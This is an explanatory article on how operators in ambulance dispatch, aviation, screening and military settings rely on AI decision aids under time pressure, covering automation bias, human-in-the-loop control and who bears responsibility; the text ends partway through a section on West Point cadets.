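# Human and AI decisions under time pressure, and who answers for them

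## What does it mean to share an urgent decision with a machine?

Soldiers, ambulance dispatchers and disaster managers often have to decide within seconds or minutes, and more and more of them do so with a decision-support system, software that analyses information or recommends an action but leaves the choice to a person. The person who acts on the machine's output or approves it is called the operator. Much of the research on this pairing comes from engineering psychology, the study of how people work with automated equipment. Lawyers and philosophers ask who answers for the result. All these settings have a short time budget, which is the time between when someone can first make the decision and when it is too late. A ship's crew facing a missile may have seconds, while an official weighing an evacuation may have hours but still not enough time to check everything.

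Ambulance dispatch is a good first example because the work is easy to picture and there is a large randomised trial. According to the 2026 scoping review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, dispatchers judge a patient's condition from what a caller tells them, set the priority, send vehicles and give instructions until help arrives. If the caller is vague, they may send too little help or too much. AI is spreading in this work. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating it, though that figure includes both centres that run it daily and those only considering it.

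### A call in Copenhagen

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of such a system at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, which handles about 130,000 calls a year. The test ran from September 2018 to the end of 2019. In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping, and the patient's chances depend heavily on someone at the scene starting chest compressions early, so the dispatcher has to recognise the arrest from the caller's words alone. During each call, a machine-learning model recalculated every second the probability that the caller was describing an arrest. When that probability passed a set threshold, the software randomly either showed a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen or suppressed it. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but those who heeded it had instructions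 to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once.

Across all the calls it processed, the model flagged 85.0% of confirmed cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But the alert hardly changed what dispatchers did. With an alert on the screen, they recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) and missed 22. Without one, they recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%), a difference small enough to be chance. Both rates exceed 77.5% because the trial counted only calls that the model had flagged. The alert appeared after 1.39 minutes on average, and dispatchers recognised the arrest after about 1.7 minutes with or without it.

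Of the 2,581 alerts assigned to the group that saw them, 2,122 (82%) were false alarms, which makes the dispatchers look better.

### Four stages of a decision

The usual way to describe how people and machines share a task comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The paper divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can leave each stage to a person, automate it partly or automate it fully.

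At the gathering stage, the Copenhagen software transcribed the call. The dispatcher still listened to the caller and chose the questions, so the software had only the answers to those questions to work with. Carey's 740 emergency communications professionals included call transcription and translation among the routine jobs that AI should start with, and both belong largely to this stage.

The Copenhagen system did its main work at the analysis stage. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, used the text of the call to predict whether it concerned a cardiac arrest. The 2025 article *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that these predictions came without reasons. An operator can therefore check such a prediction only against other evidence, which for the dispatcher includes the caller's voice. *The Responsibility Quantification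 (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) raises the case of an operator who receives everything through the system and has no independent source. That operator keeps the formal right to choose but has no basis for choosing differently from the system.

In the Copenhagen trial, the dispatcher still chose the action, but the instructions allowed only two options, which were to respond to an alert in the one prescribed way or to disregard it. Other systems propose the action itself, such as a route, a hospital or a target. The operator may then pick from a list of proposals or approve a single one, and a list leaves more of the decision to the operator.

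In the trial, people alone carried out the action. The dispatcher sent the vehicles and talked the caller through the compressions. If a machine takes over this stage too, the operator can only watch it and, if there is time, stop it. There isn't always time. Automatic emergency braking in cars, an example Douer and Meyer use, exists for emergencies that develop faster than a driver can react.

### In the loop, on the loop, and out of time

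A machine with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. The terms are most common in the debate over weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the American military's versions. A semi-autonomous weapon ("in the loop") engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. A human-supervised weapon ("on the loop") can select and engage targets by itself while an operator monitors it and can halt it. The military bases the distinction on who selects the target, so a missile that steers itself after launch still counts as in the loop if a person chose its target.

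When there is plenty of time, having a human in the loop or on the loop can produce the same result, because the operator reviews the case and either agrees or doesn't. The two arrangements differ when time runs out before the operator answers. With the operator in the loop, the system does not act, so the ambulance stays in the garage or the interceptor stays in its tube, whereas with the operator on the loop, the system goes ahead. *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) sets out five levels of human control over weapons, from a person who deliberates before every attack down to a program that attacks alone. In the loop corresponds to level three, where a human must approve an attack before it happens, and on the loop corresponds to level four, where the human has a restricted time to veto it.

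Which default is better depends on what a mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that the machine's recommendation is right in those cases where the operator has not responded by the deadline. Waiting for approval then has an expected cost of *p* times the harm of a missed action. Acting by default has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the harm of a wrong action. Acting by default comes out ahead when

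*p* / (1 − *p*) > (harm of a wrong action) / (harm of a missed action).

The relevant *p* can be far below the machine's general accuracy, since operators often stay silent because they doubt the recommendation. In Copenhagen, for example, about 18% of all alerts were correct. But Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses to calls without a confirmed arrest, or about 28 needless responses for each extra arrest recognised. Sending the vehicles automatically would have been worthwhile only if an unrecognised arrest is at least 28 times as bad as a needless trip. An ambulance service might well accept that ratio, since its dispatches with lights and sirens would have risen by only 2.7%, but 28 wrong firings for each right one would be unacceptable if the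 automatic response were a missile.

Speed is the main argument for putting people on the loop. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, ask whether it works better than in-the-loop control when hypersonic weapons shorten the time to respond, and they treat the question as open. (They define the term slightly differently, with the person on the loop controlling only the planning of what the machine will do.) But a veto is useful only if the window for using it is longer than the time a person needs to form a view. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers who had the alert took an average of 20 seconds after it appeared to recognise the arrest. A ten-second veto window would have closed before the average dispatcher recognised the arrest, in effect leaving the decision to the machine.

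The hardware doesn't settle which arrangement applies, either. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, who can step in while the drone runs the whole mission. But Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive described an operator who must make the final call on whether to engage. The same aircraft can be flown under either rule, so the orders matter as well as what the machine can do.

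### Following advice and rejecting it

An operator can rely on a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is following a machine's output, or relying on the lack of an alert, instead of checking the available evidence. It can lead to a commission error, which is acting on wrong advice, as when a dispatcher accepts a false alert although the caller has just said that the patient is talking. It can also lead to an omission error, which is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. The Copenhagen model missed 15% of the 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, or roughly 165, and a dispatcher who took the lack of an alert to mean there was no arrest would have missed them too. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting machine advice that is correct or more reliable than one's own judgement.

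Between these lies appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance, which may come from algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: a commission error, or an omission error if the "advice" was silence | Appropriate reliance |

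The table sorts outcomes but doesn't show what caused them. The 22 calls with a correct alert and no recognition belong in the upper right cell. Those dispatchers may have distrusted the software, been too busy with the caller to take in the alert, or learned from experience that four in five alerts were false. Only distrust of the software would clearly be aversion.

The upper left cell is just as hard to interpret. Dispatchers recognised 296 arrests with an alert on the screen, but the other group recognised nine in ten without one, so dispatchers would probably have recognised most of the 296 without the alert. Agreement with advice is therefore poor evidence of reliance on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.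 They also hold that a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system is merely complying, even if the results are good. That standard is demanding for urgent work, because an operator with no time to check may do best by following whichever source is right more often, and would still be judged to have failed to tell good advice from bad.

To separate influence from mere agreement, experimenters usually record a person's judgement before the advice and again after it. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used such a step-by-step procedure. (Novices took part in 20 of them, mostly on tasks from education, business or leisure, so this literature carries over to a dispatch room only with care.) When the judgement is a number, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

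weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a flood coordinator first estimates that 200 people need boats, sees that the software estimates 300, and settles on 225. The weight of advice is (225 − 200) / (300 − 200) = 0.25, so the coordinator moved a quarter of the way toward the software's estimate. Zero means that the advice had no effect, and one means that the person adopted it outright. The weight measures how much the advice influenced the person, not whether the influence was good. Moving a quarter of the way was too much if 210 people turn out to need boats, and far too little if 290 do. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. It also requires a first estimate, which people in a hurry rarely have time to write down.

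### Who was responsible?

If the patient in one of the 22 calls died, the question "Who was responsible?" would have several meanings, and the answers could differ. Douer and Meyer distinguish four meanings, drawing on the philosophical literature.

Role responsibility is the set of duties assigned to a person in advance. The dispatcher's duties included recognising arrests, while someone else had to keep the software running. Because of downtime, the software processed only about 75% of the calls during the trial.

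Causal responsibility is how much a person's own contribution determined the outcome. Douer and Meyer express it as a number between zero and one. It is high for a dispatcher who overrides the machine and low for one who approves whatever it suggests.

Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise, which depends on what they knew and could control. A dispatcher who dismissed a correct alert after a long run of false ones may deserve little blame, even if the mistake caused serious harm.

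Legal responsibility, or liability, means that a court can impose consequences on a person or an organisation, such as a penalty or a duty to pay compensation. A court can also hold liable those who took no part in the decision, such as a manufacturer that failed to install proper safeguards.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. It applies even when nothing has gone wrong. Since December 2023, Seattle's fire department has run AI on every medical call to 911. Constantin (2026) reported in *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* that the department did not tell the public and that the tool never went through the review that the city's surveillance ordinance provides for. Residents could not demand an explanation of something they did not know about, however well the tool performed.

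Problems arise when someone is responsible in one of these senses but not in another. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, although it seems someone should be. This could happen if the operator could not have known better and the developers could not have predicted what their system would do. People can also be blamed unfairly. Douer and Meyer observe that designers often keep a human in the loop to deal with unexpected events that no human could deal with, and that this person carries the moral and legal burden when the system fails. An operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over is called a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car built to absorb the force of a crash.

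## Why do people follow wrong advice, and does haste make it worse?

Whether an operator deserves blame for acting on a machine's bad advice depends partly on why they followed it. One operator may never look at the instruments, another may see that they contradict the machine and believe the machine anyway, and a third may have two seconds and no way to check. Psychologists have spent more than thirty years trying to tell these cases apart, mostly in simulators and laboratories, where they can make a machine fail on purpose and record what people do next.

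### The wrong engine

In a 1992 simulator study, pilots had to deal with an engine fire. Some had an automated checklist that advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit indicators contradicted this advice. According to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, 75% of these pilots followed the advice, while 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist also shut down the wrong engine. The automation therefore accounts for only the 50-percentage-point difference between the two groups.

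In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) also compared crews who worked from a checklist with crews who worked from memory. They concluded that crews gather less information when they perform the steps from memory, or when they rely on the checklist instead of the instruments for the aircraft's state. A crew working from memory has no machine to defer to, so part of the problem seems to come from any procedure that lets people continue without checking for themselves.

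Similar errors turn up in medicine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. They also cite a review that found rates of 6% to 11% for clinicians switching from a right answer to a wrong one after bad advice. These rates aren't comparable with the pilots' 75%, which is the share who failed in one emergency built around a wrong instruction. The clinical rates, at least as Rosbach and colleagues calculate theirs, are shares of all the decisions people made with the software, including those where its advice was right.

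### Saved effort or excess trust

The older explanation of automation bias is that it saves effort. Mosier and Skitka argued that people use a machine's output as a rule of thumb instead of searching for and comparing evidence themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues say this account draws on the idea of people as "cognitive misers", who put no more thought into a decision than they have to. The operator needn't believe that the machine is especially good, because having an answer makes further work seem unnecessary.

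The other explanation is that people trust machines too much. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treated automation bias and complacency (monitoring a machine too little) as both results of overtrust, which is believing a machine to be more reliable than it is. On this view, the pilots shut down the wrong engine because they thought the checklist was more reliable than their own judgment.

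Both explanations, saving effort and trusting the machine too much, predict that some pilots will shut down the wrong engine, so we can't tell from that error alone which one is right. If pilots are saving effort, putting the contrary evidence directly in front of them should reduce the errors, even if they think as highly of the machine as before. Seeing the machine fail should help if they trust it too much, even if checking is still just as much work.

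Researchers can also record whether people looked at the evidence. An operator who saw and understood the contrary reading but still followed the machine was not saving the effort of looking. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias. In the weak kind, the operator never consults the evidence. An operator who didn't look may have been saving effort, or may have trusted the machine completely and so seen no need to check.

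Skitka's findings on the belief that computers make better decisions are mixed. In early experiments, where all the relevant data were easy to reach, people who held this belief were much more likely to follow computer recommendations that contradicted the available information. In later work by Skitka and colleagues, the link between this belief and commission errors was fairly weak. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's group concluded that effort and attention matter more, and belief less, when the information is harder to get. That seems plausible. Ignoring contrary evidence that is already on the screen saves little effort, so people who ignore it probably have some other reason.

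In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), participants supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis. The readings that could confirm or refute it were hidden until the participant clicked on them, and each then stayed visible for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to verify most diagnoses. The click log therefore showed whether a participant had checked the diagnosis fully, partly or not at all before accepting it.

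In earlier experiments with this kind of set-up, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Those who did so tended not to verify the aid's diagnoses properly, and only a minority made the error after opening all the readings they needed. In their own second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found signs that participants made this error in three ways. Some didn't check fully, some checked and found contradictory readings but discounted them, and some opened the right readings without taking in what they showed, which the researchers compare to "looking but not seeing".

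The last group fits neither explanation well. These participants checked the instruments and didn't knowingly favor the machine's advice over them. Perhaps they expected the readings to match the advice and so saw them as matching. This is an awkward case for a court or an inquiry, because a log would show that the operator had consulted the evidence.

On balance, the evidence suggests that people usually save effort, since most of the errors came from incomplete checking. But they could still be doing so because they trust the machine. Someone deciding whether to look at a reading has to weigh the trouble of looking against the chance that the machine is wrong. Hard-to-reach data increase the trouble, and trust makes a mistake seem less likely. Either can lead them not to look, which may be why neither explanation has displaced the other.

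### Aids that almost never fail

Participants in the life-support experiments checked less if they had never seen the aid fail, for example during training. Manzey and colleagues also found that a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 chapter by Mosier and Manzey for people's more general tendency to over-rely more on highly reliable systems.

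So when an aid that has always been accurate finally fails, people are more likely to follow its wrong advice, which is a commission error. The total number of errors can still be lower, because the aid fails less often. Suppose one aid is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and its wary operators catch 60 of the errors, leaving 40. Another is wrong in only ten of 1,000 cases, and its trusting operators catch two, leaving eight. The second aid is much safer, even though its operators miss 80% of its errors and the first aid's operators miss 40%. The organisation runs into trouble if it assumes that its operators will catch rare failures as reliably as they once caught frequent ones.

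What the aid displays may also affect how much wrong advice misleads people. Manzey and colleagues describe a flight-simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong, but the aid that recommended a response did more harm. Rovira and colleagues likewise found that wrong advice on command-and-control decisions did the most damage when it was one specific recommendation. However, when Manzey and colleagues compared three aids that automated different amounts of the life-support task, automation bias was about the same with all three, so recommendations don't always mislead people more than plain information does.

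Being busy does not fully explain the errors either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* links complacency to other tasks competing for the operator's attention, as they would for a dispatcher keeping a caller on the line. But a later review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading a medical image.

Experience does not always help. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow a wrong AI reading of a mammogram, but in one of Mosier's later studies, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. The experienced pilots may have had longer to get used to automation that worked, although that is a guess.

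### Does haste make people lean on the machine?

The common claim that people rely more on machines under time pressure combines two different effects. People in a hurry may follow a decision aid more often, which helps them if the aid is better than they are. They may also fail to catch more of its errors, and only this second effect makes automation bias worse.

If people follow wrong advice to save effort, there is a straightforward reason to expect them to do so more often when rushed, because each look at the evidence takes up a larger share of their time. There is less reason to expect this if they follow it because they trust the machine too much, since a shorter deadline doesn't make the machine seem any better. A shorter deadline might, however, make people less sure of themselves.

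The main experiments gave the following results.

| Task | Time limits | What changed under greater haste |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets in drone images | Less or more time | People relied on the aid more, which helped if it was reliable and hurt if it was not |
| Assigning uninhabited vehicles to missions | 12 or 25 seconds | People used the advice less accurately and caught fewer of its errors |
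| Screening luggage X-rays | 5 or 10 seconds | Accuracy fell, with no sign of more reliance |
| Screening luggage X-rays | 4.5 or 9 seconds | Aided performance fell if the advice came first, but not if it came after people's own inspection |
| Searching simulated medical images | Less or more time | People searched less, but did no worse if they had a reliable aid |
| Matching pairs of faces | 2, 5 or 10 seconds | People changed their answers more often, with no clear rise in accepted errors |
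| Estimating the share of tumour cells | 10 seconds or no limit | Reliance rose, while automation bias was equally frequent |

The claim that haste increases reliance draws heavily on experiments by Rice and Keller. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. Those with less time depended on the aid more, which improved the overall result when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable. The researchers thought time pressure might correct under-reliance, because people with plenty of time were ignoring good advice.

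*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes a related study by Rice and Keller in which operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply and did as well as the aid alone or even better. The 2013 follow-up varied the difficulty of the search and found that time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find. That makes sense, because a person who can spot the target unaided has less to gain from following the aid's advice.

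Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* comes closest to showing that haste makes automation bias worse. Participants assigned uninhabited vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting software's advice. When they had 12 seconds for each decision instead of 25, they used the advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload. Participants in a hurry also detected fewer of the software's errors, according to Salatino and colleagues. Giving participants more insight into the advice improved their decisions in general but didn't cancel the effect of haste, perhaps because people in a hurry didn't have time to take in the additional information.

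*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) found no sign that haste made people rely more on an automated aid. In the experiment, 45 novices had either 5 or 10 seconds to look for a gun or knife in an X-ray image. They could see only a small rectangle of the image at a time, which they moved with the mouse. In half the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated beforehand whether the bag contained a threat. Average accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5, and participants with less time missed more weapons. The effect of haste was about the same with the aid as without it.

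Rieger and colleagues suggest that ignoring the aid made some sense, because participants did slightly better alone (88.3%) than with it (86.3%). Their data support this for participants with 10 seconds but not for those with 5. The researchers calculated sensitivity, a measure of how well someone can tell bags with weapons from bags without them. The aid scored 2.59, while people averaged 2.81 with 10 seconds and 1.96 with 5. People with 5 seconds therefore did worse on average than the aid, but they didn't rely on it more than people with 10 seconds did. They probably had no way of knowing that the aid was better, since the researchers had warned them that it could err without telling them how often.

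Salatino and colleagues also describe two other luggage experiments, in which Rieger and Manzey gave participants 4.5 or 9 seconds. When the advice came before participants inspected the X-ray, time pressure reduced performance with or without an aid. When it came after the inspection, time pressure reduced performance only among people working without an aid. Time pressure had improved overall performance in the drone studies, but it did not in either of these experiments. People working with the aid also mostly did worse than the aid alone.

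A later search task gave a more favourable result. In Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, participants looked for target letters in a simulated medical image. Those working alone got worse under time pressure, but those with a highly reliable aid did not. Participants searched less of the image when they were under time pressure and when they had the aid, which suggests that they accepted advice without fully checking it. Even so, the aid alone was more sensitive than the person and the aid together.

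### More reliance, but not clearly more errors

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether the two faces belonged to the same person. Participants answered, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and then answered again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

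Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of trials when they had 2 seconds, compared with 14.8% when they had 10 seconds. Hurried first answers are wrong more often, so a system that is nearly always right will disagree with them more often. As Hua and colleagues note, this gave hurried participants more chances to change their minds. They could have changed more answers even if they gave the system the same weight in every disagreement, although the paper's title describes the result as greater reliance.

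The results are inconclusive on whether time pressure makes people accept more wrong advice. When the system was wrong, participants' accuracy fell after they saw its verdict, by a relative 44% in the 2-second condition and 31% in the 10-second condition. The difference is in the expected direction but wasn't statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

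Participants were more likely to change their answer when they were less confident in their first judgement. When they had called it a guess, they switched to the system's answer in 30% of the trials where the system was right and 33% of those where it was wrong. When they had called it definite, they switched in 6.7% of trials, whether the system was right or wrong. This suggests that they relied on how sure they were and could barely tell whether a given piece of advice was good. The faces were no longer on the screen, so they had little to check the advice against.

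Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 professionals, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a task they do at work. Two weeks later, the participants estimated the same images again with an AI prediction on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. The researchers counted a case as automation bias when an expert had been right alone but gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong AI prediction.

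This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The number was 19 out of 280 with the countdown and 19 out of 280 without it. (The 560 include images on which the AI was right, where automation bias in this sense was impossible, so experts faced with a bad prediction gave way more often than 7% of the time.)

Reliance did increase with the countdown, from an average of 0.48 to 0.54 on a version of the weight of advice that always lies between zero and one. The errors also seemed to get larger. The experts' estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points in the 19 cases of automation bias without time pressure, and by 27.8 in the 19 cases with it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that haste made the bias more severe but no more frequent. The evidence on severity is weak because the errors varied widely within each small group, with standard deviations of 17 and 21 points, so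 a gap of about 8 points between the averages could easily be chance. The equal counts aren't strong evidence either, since 38 cases are too few to rule out a moderate increase in frequency.

In this study, AI support lowered the experts' average error, with and without the countdown. But the experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold 67 times after first estimating on the other side. Of those switches, 38 turned a right answer into a wrong one and 29 turned a wrong answer into a right one. Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people don't always give the same estimate for the same image two weeks later.

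Experiments with soldiers haven't settled whether haste makes people follow more wrong advice. *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint on cadets and officers, found that AI led them to follow more bad recommendations, but that time pressure did not increase this effect.

The common claim holds only in part. Several experiments found that people relied more on advice when hurried, but the increase in the face-matching study may come mostly from worse first answers. There is less evidence that hurried people accept more of a machine's errors, and it comes mainly from Tatasciore and Loft's vehicle task and the drone studies with an unreliable aid.

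### Why the experiments disagree

The biggest difference is probably how good the aid was compared with the person. In the drone studies, a highly reliable aid helped with targets that were hard to find, so complying was a good strategy. The luggage aid was right 85% of the time on a task that unhurried novices could do better alone. People may also seek more help when they notice that a task is hard. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that participants asked an aid for help more often on difficult tasks and gave more weight to its answers, and that an unreliable aid could then limit their performance. Haste may therefore increase reliance indirectly, because it makes most tasks harder.

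Time limits also vary in how much pressure they put on people. Rieger and colleagues point out that the earlier studies with Rice used much tighter limits than their own, which may have left participants no choice but to depend on the aid. Ten seconds may be enough for one judgement but not for another. The important comparison is between the time allowed and the time a proper check takes, and few of these experiments measured it.

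It also matters whether people see the advice before or after they inspect the evidence. If the advice comes first, they can use it to decide how long to look, or whether to look at all. In the luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, participants with an aid stopped searching harmless bags sooner. People who have already inspected the evidence can compare the advice with their own judgement, which may be why haste did less harm when the advice came second. Asking for a first judgement takes time, though, so it isn't always possible in an emergency.

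The effort needed to check the advice varied just as much. Checking took a few clicks in the life-support task, while luggage screeners had to drag a small window across an image. Participants in the face-matching study couldn't check at all once they had seen the advice. An experiment in which checking takes no effort will tend to find that people save little effort by following advice, and one in which checking is impossible can only measure whose judgement people prefer.

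People can use a machine more without deferring to it more. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, found that people planning simulated missile strikes called on the automation more often when time was short, but their strategies for solving the problem did not change significantly. A planner who asks the software to do more of the calculation may still choose the plan.

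### When a hurried check is worse than none

None of these experiments shows whether people in a hurry should check the aid's advice. A quick check isn't necessarily better than none, because it catches some of the aid's errors but also leads the operator to reject some correct advice.

Take an aid that answers a yes-or-no question and is right 90% of the time. Because there are only two answers, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right one. Suppose that an operator with enough time catches 80% of the aid's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its right answers. In a hurry, the same operator catches only 40% of the errors and wrongly overrides 15% of the right answers. These figures are invented for illustration. Over 1,000 decisions, the aid is right 900 times and wrong 100 times, with these results:

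| What the operator does | Errors caught | Right answers spoiled | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 900 (90.0%) |
| Checks without hurry | 80 | 45 | 935 (93.5%) |
| Checks in a hurry | 40 | 135 | 805 (80.5%) |

The unhurried check is worth making. The hurried one still catches 40 errors, but it is much worse than accepting everything. Right answers are nine times as common as wrong ones, so a checker has many more chances to introduce an error than to correct one.

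In general, let *r* be the share of cases in which the aid is right, *c* the share of its errors that a check catches, and *f* the share of its right answers that a check wrongly overrides. Then

accuracy with checking = *r*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *r*)*c*,

and checking beats accepting everything when

*c* / *f* > *r* / (1 − *r*).

For an aid that is right 90% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The unhurried check exceeds this with a ratio of 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, but the hurried check falls short at 0.40 / 0.15, or about 2.7. Rearranging the formula shows that a check stops being useful when the aid's reliability reaches *c* / (*c* + *f*), which is about 94% for the unhurried check and about 73% for the hurried one. If the aid improves to 95% while the operator stays the same, even the unhurried check does more harm than good.

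People do override good advice at rates like those in the example. In the face-matching study, participants would have been right in 92.3% of trials if they had copied the system's answers, but their final answers were right in only 78.9%. The system's errors can account for at most 7.7 points of the 21.1% they got wrong. In at least 13.4% of trials, then, they answered wrongly although the system had given them the right answer. That is about one in seven of the system's correct answers, close to the 15% assumed for the hurried check. Most of these participants probably thought they were using their judgement sensibly.

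The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they rarely are in an emergency. The hurried check in the example spoils 135 right answers to catch 40 errors. It is still worthwhile if following wrong advice is more than about 3.4 times as harmful as rejecting right advice (135 / 40). As with the choice between waiting and acting by default, such a difference in harm is more likely for a weapon than for an ambulance.

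An average of 90% may also hide large differences between cases. Suppose the aid is right in 99% of routine cases but only half of the unusual ones. The same hurried check would raise accuracy from 50% to 62.5% in the unusual cases but lower it from 99% to about 85% in the routine ones. An operator who can recognise the unusual cases should check those and accept the rest. But recognising them also takes attention, and someone who has never seen the aid fail may not know what an unusual case looks like.

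It can be rational for an operator without that knowledge to follow the aid when time is short, and calling this a bias would be misleading. Jovchevski and colleagues similarly argue that errors due to an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias, and they don't apply the term to operators who had too little time to verify the output.

Even so, an operator who sensibly accepts every recommendation catches none of the aid's 100 errors in every 1,000 decisions. If the organisation put the operator there to stop those errors, no one is now doing that job. The organisation's records may not show this, because an approval given without a check looks the same as one given after a careful review.

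## Do soldiers trust machine advice too much or too little?

Armed forces count on operators to catch a targeting system's mistakes before anyone fires, but many lawyers and ethicists expect operators to fail. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that these scholars often assume, often without experimental evidence, that soldiers will come to approve the machine's advice almost automatically. Shereshevsky points out that research on algorithm aversion instead suggests that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. Until recently, few experiments with soldiers could help decide between the two views.

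### Friend or foe?

The best-known experiment on this question tested the general public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan, to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five images with immediate feedback, then had 10 or 7 seconds to classify each of ten more images in which part of the aircraft was hidden.

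After most answers, participants received a second identification from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their own. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still being tested and trained. They decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

Horowitz and Kahn examined how often people changed their answer after AI advice, and how this varied with their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. For an otherwise average participant, the estimated chance of switching was 20% at the lowest level of this AI background, peaked at 25% at a moderate level and fell to 16% at the highest. The researchers attribute this to a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. On this account, people with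 no experience of AI are wary of it, people with a little expect too much of it, and people with a lot know its limits.

But the curve counts both switches that corrected a mistake and switches that introduced one. The lower rate among people who know AI well could therefore mean that they accepted fewer errors or that they refused more good advice. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence for the first explanation. Among participants who did badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected an error rather than introduced one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

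The right-hand end of the curve is also based on very few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran up to about 0.9, and only 25 of the 9,000 fully answered both quiz questions about AI. The 16% estimate therefore depends partly on the shape of the curve the researchers chose to fit.

Most participants were also poor at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct out of five practice images, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. A person who can't tell the aircraft apart risks little by taking advice, and participants who got every practice image wrong switched more often after AI advice (over 25% of the time) than those with a perfect score (18%). People also switched more in the harder rounds, but the effect of haste can't be separated out, because difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden.

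### Cadets and civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy, in May 2025. All were taking a compulsory course in international relations and earned a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. The researchers compared them with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

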